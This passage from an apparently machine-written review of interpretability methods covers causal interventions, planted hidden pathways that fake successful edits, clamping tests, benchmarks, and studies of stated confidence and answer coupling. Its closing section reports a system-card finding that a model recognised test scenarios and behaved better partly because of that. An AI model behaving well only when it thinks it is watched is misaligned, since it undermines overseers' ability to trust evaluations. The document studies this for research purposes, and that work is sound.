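where *x* is the MLP's input at the last token, *u* is a chosen direction and *b* is slightly above the largest value of *u*·*x* on any benchmark prompt. The unit is therefore zero on all of those prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. If an edit pushes *x* beyond the natural maximum by one standard deviation, the unit changes the logit difference by about 3.

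The pathways came in four types:

- New units that change the output directly.
- Units that drive one existing neuron.
- Units that spread the same drive over 64 neurons.
- Units that drive 128 neurons but keep each within its natural range, so that only the combination is unusual.

The first three types, unlike the fourth, are easy to see in individual neurons. To label an edit, the researchers reran it with the pathways switched off and counted a success as false if the answer reversed. They also recorded whether the pathways supplied more than half of the logit difference. The next table gives the share of DAS successes for which this was true when DAS searched with the pathways in place.

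| Model | Gender, visible types | Gender, in-range type | Agreement, visible types | Agreement, in-range type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 90–95% | 16.5% | 0.2–7% | 6.7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 15.9% | 17–26% | 17.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 5.7% | 46–47% | 13.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 24.9% | 47–76% | 38.2% |

On the gender task, the search nearly always ended on a visible pathway when one was available. GPT-2's results on the agreement task show that this isn't inevitable. Liu and Chen attribute those results to a strong natural signal for number, but the larger models relied on the pathways much more often on the same task.

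Edits can also activate a hidden pathway without a search. Directions that DAS had learned before the pathways were planted also activated the visible ones when the researchers applied these directions at up to four times normal strength. On the gender task, 31% to 77% of the resulting successes came mainly from the pathways.

These percentages aren't estimates of how often DAS gives misleading results in practice, because the researchers designed the pathways to be effective and ordinary models may contain nothing comparable.

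### Why distance from natural states fails

An obvious way to catch false successes is to measure how far the edited embedding is from the nearest natural one. Liu and Chen scored this method by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen false success has a larger distance than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

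On the gender task, nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so false successes were usually closer to natural states than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small edit is enough to trigger a planted pathway, while changing the answer by the normal route often takes a larger one. The procedure from Grant and colleagues adds an edit's divergence to natural states and checks whether the output changes. Its scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.87 across models, tasks and pathway types.

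### The clamping test

Liu and Chen got better results by examining what happens after the edit:

1. Run the unedited model on many prompts and group them by answer.
2. For each later MLP neuron, record the range of its values at the last token in each group, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at either end.
3. Make the edit and record the logit difference and the answer.
4. Repeat the edited run, forcing every later neuron into its range for that answer. Do this layer by layer, so that each layer receives the corrected output of the ones before it.
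5. Divide the loss in the logit difference by the typical size of a natural logit difference.

In symbols, the score is

$$\frac{\max\big(0,\;\mathrm{sign}(D)\,(D-D_{\text{clamped}})\big)}{\mathrm{median}_x\,|D(x)|}$$

where *D* is the logit difference after the edit. Suppose an edit changes the difference from 3 to −4, clamping brings it back to −0.5, and natural differences are typically 3 in size. The edit loses 3.5, for a score of about 1.17. Liu and Chen flag any score above 1.

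For the three visible types, the test separated false successes from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00. The results for newly added units are little more than a sanity check, because these units have a natural range of zero and clamping switches them off. The results for existing neurons are more informative.

The test usually fails when every neuron stays within its range. On these pathways it scored 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models, while in GPT-2 it scored 0.94 on agreement but 0.54 on gender. A revised version accounts for combinations of neurons by moving each layer's activity towards nearby natural examples before clamping. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both tasks in the Pythia models and on agreement in Qwen. On gender, it scored only 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2, so no version is reliable yet.

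Clamping also covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway that works through attention. Later components may compensate for the clamping, so the loss is an imperfect measure of what the edit depended on.

### The exception in Qwen

In the unmodified models, the test flagged almost none of the standard methods' successes, but it would have missed nearly all pathways that work through unusual combinations.

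Liu and Chen then made the search harder by barring DAS from the directions in which the embeddings vary most and from the direction it originally found. In Pythia-6.9B, when they excluded only one direction of greatest variation, DAS still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of those 2,232 successes triggered the test. The model probably encodes the relevant information along more directions than Liu and Chen excluded.

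In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, the test flagged 49 of 154 successes on agreement and 10 of 71 on gender under the same restriction. All the flagged edits were at the last token, and some lost up to six times a typical logit difference. They pushed neurons that are active in ordinary runs beyond their usual values. Copying the whole embedding at the same site produced no such cases. Liu and Chen call the flagged edits candidates for false successes, since nobody knows the correct answer in an unmodified model.

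Their penalty on unusual later activity kept DAS away from most of the visible pathways in GPT-2 and lowered the success rate on the gender task only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS had no access to the genuine directions, the penalty made it succeed less often, but nearly all of its remaining successes still came mainly from the planted pathways. A success rate from a restricted search is therefore poor evidence that the model has a second copy of the property.

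### Linking two unrelated properties

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a false success that needs no dormant direction. They imagine a model with an extra neuron that encodes whether a subject is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the verb is singular or plural. An edit can link the two and make it look as if gender determines the verb's number.

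Suppose the state is (gender, number), with −1 for masculine or singular and +1 for feminine or plural. The logit for "are" minus the logit for "is" equals three times the number coordinate. The target, "The man next to the counter", has the state (−1, −1), and the source, "The woman next to the counter", has (1, −1). Patching along the direction halfway between the gender and number axes gives (0, 0), which makes "is" and "are" equally likely.

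A rotation, as in DAS, has to read and write along the same direction, but a more general linear map can read the sum of the two coordinates and write only to the second. The sums differ by 2, so the edit produces (−1, 1), and the model scores "are" higher by 3. The rotation would have been enough if the gender coordinate had been twice as large.

Sutter and colleagues found such links in real models, in agreement and in two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. In the example, the edited state is the ordinary state for a plural masculine subject, and later layers respond to it normally, so neither a distance measure nor the clamping test would detect anything unusual. The mistake is in the claim about what normally sets the plural signal.

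### Any network, any algorithm

The problem becomes extreme if the map can also be nonlinear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a flexible enough map can align any network with any algorithm for the same task, so that every swap of a variable gives the predicted answer. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as prompts are.
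- Different inputs produce different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's variables in order.
- The network solves the task.

The first assumption holds for text. The researchers prove that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random initial weights, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in principle, but language models seem able to produce all their tokens in practice. With all three, the map can act as a very large lookup table. Each state identifies its input, so the map can assign that state whatever values the algorithm needs, then convert the result of a swap into a state that gives the required output.

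The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn one. They tried to match Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million weights to an algorithm for choosing between two names. Nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights. These models can't do the task, which breaks the fifth assumption, so the map must have supplied the missing computation. Linear maps came close to full accuracy only on the fully trained model.

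On the task of judging whether two pairs both match or both don't, even nonlinear maps left accuracy near the 50% expected by chance for an algorithm that stores the first object's identity. The researchers attribute this to the maps' limited capacity. In the name task, accuracy was also low when the test sentences contained names absent from training.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that it is less damaging than it seems. In a minimal sense, the network implements every such algorithm, because the map would let someone control its output exactly as the algorithm predicts. But an explanation should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, and an arbitrary map gives no reason to expect its predictions to hold there. The paper cites work by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear maps helped predict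 a model's behaviour on altered tasks, such as when a question about whether a price lies between two numbers was changed from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

This reply treats successful prediction, rather than a good fit, as the evidence. It also gives a partial reason to prefer linear maps. They have less capacity to compute an answer themselves, so a linear map that works on new inputs probably relies on something the network already computes. But networks encode some properties nonlinearly, so a linear map isn't always the right choice. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the choice of map has to depend on what the researcher has reason to believe about the property.

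### Narrowing the search

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in layer embeddings instead of inside an MLP. Everything a layer writes at a token goes into that token's embedding, so an earlier signal at the same token can't bypass the edit as it can bypass an MLP. Searching there removes the most obvious source of disconnected directions, but it isn't sufficient, since Liu and Chen made all their edits in layer embeddings, including the suspicious ones in Qwen.

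The training data matters at least as much. Wu and colleagues ask for many training pairs and a separate set of test pairs, which rules out a direction that only memorises one answer. New names or nouns make a better test than new combinations of old ones, as the failure of the nonlinear maps shows. But if gender and verb number are linked in the data, even this test might not separate the two directions, because both could work for nouns left out of the search.

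The effect of changing the prompt sets a stricter limit on the edit. Replacing "man" with "woman" doesn't make an English speaker, or a competent model, switch from "is" to "are", so an edit that is supposed to change only gender should leave the verb alone. Training the edit to match the effect of the prompt change, as Tanyel and Ayvaz do, would not reward edits that link gender to the verb.

This limit doesn't help when the false route and the true one lead to the same answer. A model might hold one copy of the subject's number that it never uses and another that controls the verb. An edit could read the unused copy and write to the other, and the verb would change just as it does when "boy" becomes "boys" in the prompt. The edit would also work on new nouns. To detect the false route, the experimenter would have to change the two copies separately, and would therefore need to suspect already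 that there are two.

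## Controls, and two recent studies checked against them

An edit can produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. No single check rules out every such reason, so a careful study combines several. The checks below are roughly in the order an experimenter has to plan them.

### What to look for

The experimenter should write down the expected result before making the edit, because researchers can explain almost any change in the output afterwards. The best predictions also distinguish between rival hypotheses. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) describes a multiple-choice question with the options X, C, P and A, where C is right. The experimenter copies a subspace of the model's internal state from a source prompt with the options K, B, Q and D, where D is right. If the subspace encodes the position of the right answer, the model should answer A, the fourth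 option in its own prompt. If it encodes the letter, the model should answer D. Any other letter counts against both hypotheses.

A prediction can also specify the size of the effect relative to that of copying the whole embedding. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a learned direction for sentiment that scored 109.8% on a measure where copying the whole state scores 100%. The extra 9.8 percentage points are not additional evidence for the direction.

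Held-out prompts catch edits that work only on the prompts used to find them. The experimenter should also choose the layer, token and strength on separate data. If the effect mostly disappears with new nouns, the claim fails. The test set should include prompt pairs that differ in the property and pairs that don't. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a method for finding causal variables, scores these two groups separately. If most pairs shouldn't change the answer, an edit that does nothing gets a high average across both groups.

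A matched control repeats the edit at a neighbouring token or along another direction, to test whether any equally large disturbance would have the same effect. A similar effect from the control counts against the claim. The usual control for concept erasure, removing a random direction, is weak. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, a random direction captures on average 1/768, or 0.13%, of a vector's squared length, so removing it barely changes anything. A stricter control removes a direction along which the embeddings vary as much as they do along the concept's direction, such as one for verb tense.

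Varying the strength of an edit shows whether the output changes with it. In the agreement example, small steps towards "plural" should gradually lower the logit difference, and steps the other way should raise it. If the difference doesn't change until the coordinate is far outside its ordinary range, or if steps in both directions have the same effect, that counts against the claim.

An edit can pass these checks and still change much more than the intended property. Completeness and selectivity measure changes only in the intended property and one neighbouring property. Perplexity on ordinary text and accuracy on an unrelated test can detect broader changes. If either gets worse at the edit strength where the effect appears, general damage to the model may explain the effect.

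Measuring how far an edited state is from the model's natural states is a weaker check. Researchers use it to catch edits that work through states the model never reaches, but it gives many false alarms. In a small synthetic network, Liu and Chen set thresholds on three distance measures that caught 90% of the edits that depended on a planted pathway. The same thresholds also flagged 93% to nearly 100% of the edits whose divergence was harmless. A large distance is a reason to run the clamping test, and the claim is in doubt if that test flags the edit.

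Different kinds of edit should also agree. For example, compensation can hide the effect of an ablation but not of a patch, so the two are unlikely to fail in the same way. If patching a state changes the answer but ablating it does not, the experimenter has to find a backup or give up the claim that the model needs that state. Two edits along the same learned direction corroborate each other only weakly, because any error in the direction affects both.

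### RAVEL and MIB

Benchmarks apply some of these controls to many methods at once. RAVEL, which Jing Huang and colleagues published in 2024, tests whether an edit can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. In an example from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a successful edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but its answer for the language spoken there is still French.

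*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a broader benchmark with four tasks: choosing between two names, two-digit arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. Its private test sets guard against methods that overfit the public examples. Among methods for finding variables, DAS did best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual entries of the embedding.

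A later version of MIB includes RAVEL's questions about the continents, countries and languages of cities. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores below for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Each score is an interchange intervention accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What the edit copies | Continent | Country | Language |
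|---|---|---|---|
| Whole embedding | 53 (62) | 47 (53) | 47 (57) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 (72) | 50 (57) | 55 (57) |
| Selected entries of the embedding | 68 (80) | 53 (59) | 58 (64) |
| DAS subspace | 75 (83) | 58 (64) | 63 (70) |
| DAS with one nonlinear step | 84 (89) | 70 (79) | 72 (79) |
| DAS with a small network added in training | 83 (89) | 70 (78) | 72 (79) |

The last two rows come from the only team to enter this part of the 2025 competition. Arad and colleagues warn that such flexible maps may learn the variable themselves instead of finding it in the model. Until someone tries the same maps on a model with random weights, the higher scores are not evidence of a better method.

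The newest method, from Muratore and Mathis in November 2026, needs less preparation. The researcher supplies only the possible answers and a rule for which one a swap should produce, and the method reads the expected answers from the unedited model. It matches supervised alignment on MIB with equal data and training. Muratore and Mathis point out that the accuracy score uses only the answer that the hypothesised algorithm gives. A high score is therefore evidence for a pattern of answers, which other algorithms may also predict.

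The scores have other weaknesses:

- **They hide excess effects.** On RAVEL's language questions in a Llama model with 3 billion weights, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS had a larger effect than replacing the whole prompt on all 100 test pairs. Accuracy records only which answer wins.
- **Random features do fairly well.** For sparse autoencoders, RAVEL's score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at preserving the others. Fully trained ones scored about 0.72 to 0.74 in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, and a version with a random, frozen encoder scored 0.63. An edit that does nothing would get 0.5, so the random version achieved more than half of the gain over doing nothing.
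- **A low score is ambiguous.** MIB's proposed variable for addition is the carried one. In Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, DAS reached only 35% at its best layer, the same as copying the whole embedding. Either DAS missed the variable or Gemma doesn't add that way.

For most of these tasks, the benchmark specifies what a correct edit should do, but nobody knows which variables the model uses. Mueller and colleagues include one exception, a model they trained to contain a known circuit for the name task. They scored how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the others, where guessing scores 0.5. A gradient-based estimate of patching scored 0.81. Patching the connections one at a time scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of a random ranking, although the same method was among the best on this task in GPT-2. They suggest that it did poorly on some models because they ran it on fewer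 prompts, since it is slow, and because effects measured one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many connections together.

### How models compute stated confidence

Many applications prompt a model to rate its confidence in an answer. Kumaran and colleagues studied whether the model computes this rating while answering or only when asked for it. They had Gemma 3 27B answer trivia questions. Then, in a new prompt, they gave it each question with its answer and had it choose one of ten confidence ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

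The newline after the answer comes before the request for a rating, and the model can't attend to later tokens. If it computes confidence only when asked, steering confidence at the newline should therefore have no effect. The researchers made five kinds of edit at the newline and, as a control, at the next token.

| Edit | Newline after the answer | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Steering towards high or low confidence | Rating rises or falls | No effect |
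| Restoring the embedding after corrupting the answer | 24.3% of confidence recovered | −1.4% |
| Replacing the embedding with an average | Partial disruption | No effect |
| Swapping in an embedding from another question | Rating moves towards the other question's | No effect |
| Blocking the last token's attention to it | About 21% of ratings change | About 10% |

The disturbance was similar at both tokens. When the answer was corrupted, for example, the embedding at each token still had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to its original. But restoring the original embedding helped only at the newline. Probes could also read confidence at the token after the newline, so a probe alone would not have singled out the newline.

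The study does well on several other checks. The two hypotheses predicted different results. Steering worked best at layers 21 to 25 at the newline and at layers 30 to 35 at the last token, as expected if the information moves from the newline to the last token. The steering vector came from separate questions that Gemma had answered correctly, so it doesn't simply separate right answers from wrong ones. Reversing the vector reversed the effect. Swaps between two questions with the same confidence changed the rating less than swaps between different levels, so the content of the donor's answer probably doesn't explain the result.

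Kumaran and colleagues repeated the work with two more sets of questions and two other models. In one of these models, Magistral, which reasons in writing before it answers, different edits gave different results. Restoring or swapping the newline's embedding changed the rating, but averaging it had no more effect than averaging the control token's. The researchers suggest that the last token can also get the information from the written reasoning. They could decode confidence there with probes, but no one has used an edit to test whether the model uses that information. A similar discrepancy appeared in Gemma with the main prompt. Blocking the last token's attention to the newline had no effect, while blocking all later tokens' attention to it changed about 20% of ratings. The 21% in the table comes from a shorter prompt, with fewer tokens between the newline and the last token.

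A single newline embedding restores only a quarter of the lost confidence, which leaves much of the mechanism unlocated. The researchers measured distance from natural states for three of the five edits and found that the stronger steering pushed states outside the natural range. They report no test of unrelated abilities, so the steering may also have changed other judgements.

The newline may also encode something that correlates with confidence, such as how familiar the subject of the question is. The model's probabilities for its answer explain only 10% of the variation in its confidence ratings, and the newline's embedding explains a further 38%, so the signal reflects more than the answer's fluency. But the researchers matched the swapped questions only for length. Swaps between questions on familiar and unfamiliar subjects, matched for the model's confidence, would separate the two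 explanations.

### How a model's own answer steers its next

Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, studied 22 open models with 0.5 to 73 billion weights. The material was six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 subjects, which gives 3,600 ordered pairs. Armstrong inserted "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to one question, such as "Is chess a sport?", and then asked another, such as "Is chess mainly a hobby?". The two conversations differ in exactly one token. The effect of the first answer, called the coupling, is

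$$\kappa = \ell(q_2\mid\text{Yes})-\ell(q_2\mid\text{No})$$

where ℓ is the logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no" for the second question. In 21 of the models, the first answer changed the probability of "yes" by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. The change was often in the opposite direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, a first "Yes" made a second "yes" less likely for 81% of pairs.

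To locate the effect, Armstrong took the difference between the answer token's embeddings in the two conversations and added it to the "No" conversation, one layer at a time. This reproduced the whole coupling in early layers but less and less of it in later ones, because the tokens after the answer already contained the information. Armstrong targeted the layers over which the reproduced share fell from about 90% to about 10% for ablation. Armstrong averaged the differences over many questions to get one direction per layer, then set every token's coordinate along that direction to its average for ordinary text.

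In the 19 instruction-tuned models, between −3% and 15% of the coupling remained after ablating the direction that separates the "Yes" and "No" conversations, compared with 75% to 106% after ablating a random direction. The random direction is a weak control. The two conversations differ only in the words "Yes" and "No", and the ablated direction is the average difference between the model's internal states in them, so removing it makes those states nearly alike. A random direction contains almost none of that difference. A harder control would be a direction learned from "yes" and "no" in sentences where neither is an answer. If ablating that direction also removed the coupling, the original direction would represent the word rather than a commitment to an answer.

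Better evidence comes from the prediction that the more closely two questions' directions align, the more strongly the first answer should shift the second the same way. Each direction comes from one question alone, yet their similarity predicted this coupling for new subjects with a rank correlation of 0.43 to 0.85. The correlation was still 0.27 to 0.68 after Armstrong accounted for how similar the questions were and how similar the states before the answers were. In 10 of 12 models with random weights, the correlation was within 0.13 of zero.

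Armstrong chose the layers and directions using half of the subjects, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with three separate groups of subjects. But both halves used the same question wordings, so the ablations were not tested on new ones.

The side effects were sometimes severe. The next table gives perplexity as a multiple of its value without the edit, and the change in MMLU in percentage points. "Answers kept" is the share of questions, asked on their own, to which the model still gave the same answer. The right half shows the results when the ablation skips each text's first token. In many models, that token receives much of the attention and has very large activations.

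| Model | Perplexity | MMLU | Answers kept | Perplexity, first token spared | MMLU | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 15.40 | −23.2 | 83% | 1.10 | −1.7 | 94% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.81 | −0.3 | 93% | 1.00 | −0.3 | 95% |
| Qwen3 4B | 1.44 | −1.5 | 66% | 1.01 | +1.3 | 66% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.86 | −1.3 | 72% | 1.00 | +0.7 | 60% |

Leaving the first token out of the ablation kept the increase in perplexity to 1.3% or less in 18 of the 19 models, and the ablation still removed at least 86% of the coupling. But in Qwen3 1.7B, it reversed 40% of the answers to single questions, a change that measuring perplexity and MMLU would not have revealed. The direction evidently carries some of the model's general leaning towards yes or no, as Armstrong acknowledges. Tests of side effects should therefore include abilities closely related to the edited one.

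Armstrong also tried weaker ablations and narrower bands of layers, but in the four models in the table, these lowered perplexity only by leaving more of the coupling in place. Armstrong did not directly check whether the edited states are natural. The distance the ablation moved the first token along the direction was unrelated to the rise in perplexity (a rank correlation of 0.01), but the rise was larger in models where the direction aligned more closely with the main direction of variation in ordinary text (0.73).

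Graded edits would be easy to misread here, because later layers respond differently to the direction in different models. In one version of Qwen3 4B, a step towards "Yes" pushed the next answer towards "no" for 96% of questions. When Armstrong changed that model's instructions from answering as a survey respondent to answering as a helpful assistant, the share of pairs with a positive coupling rose from 12% to 81%. The direction therefore can't simply encode a tendency to be consistent.

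All the first answers were inserted and all the questions were yes-or-no, so the results may differ for answers the model writes itself or gives on a scale. Putting the same "Yes" in a user's message would test whether it matters that the earlier answer is presented as the model's own.

### A case from a system card

Developers have also used such edits to assess models before release. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), Anthropic reported that the model often recognised when a scenario was a test, and so might have behaved well partly for that reason. Its researchers suppressed internal representations related to fake or suspicious scenarios and measured harmful behaviour again. Harmful behaviour became more common in some of these runs, which suggests that recognising the tests had accounted for part of the good behaviour.

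The most important control for such a claim is to suppress unrelated representations equally strongly, since any large disturbance might weaken a model's safety training. A representation of suspicious content may also help a model detect scams or harmful requests, so suppressing it could make the model behave worse even in a scenario it had never taken for a test. To check for this side effect, researchers could apply the same edit to harmful requests that don't look like tests.
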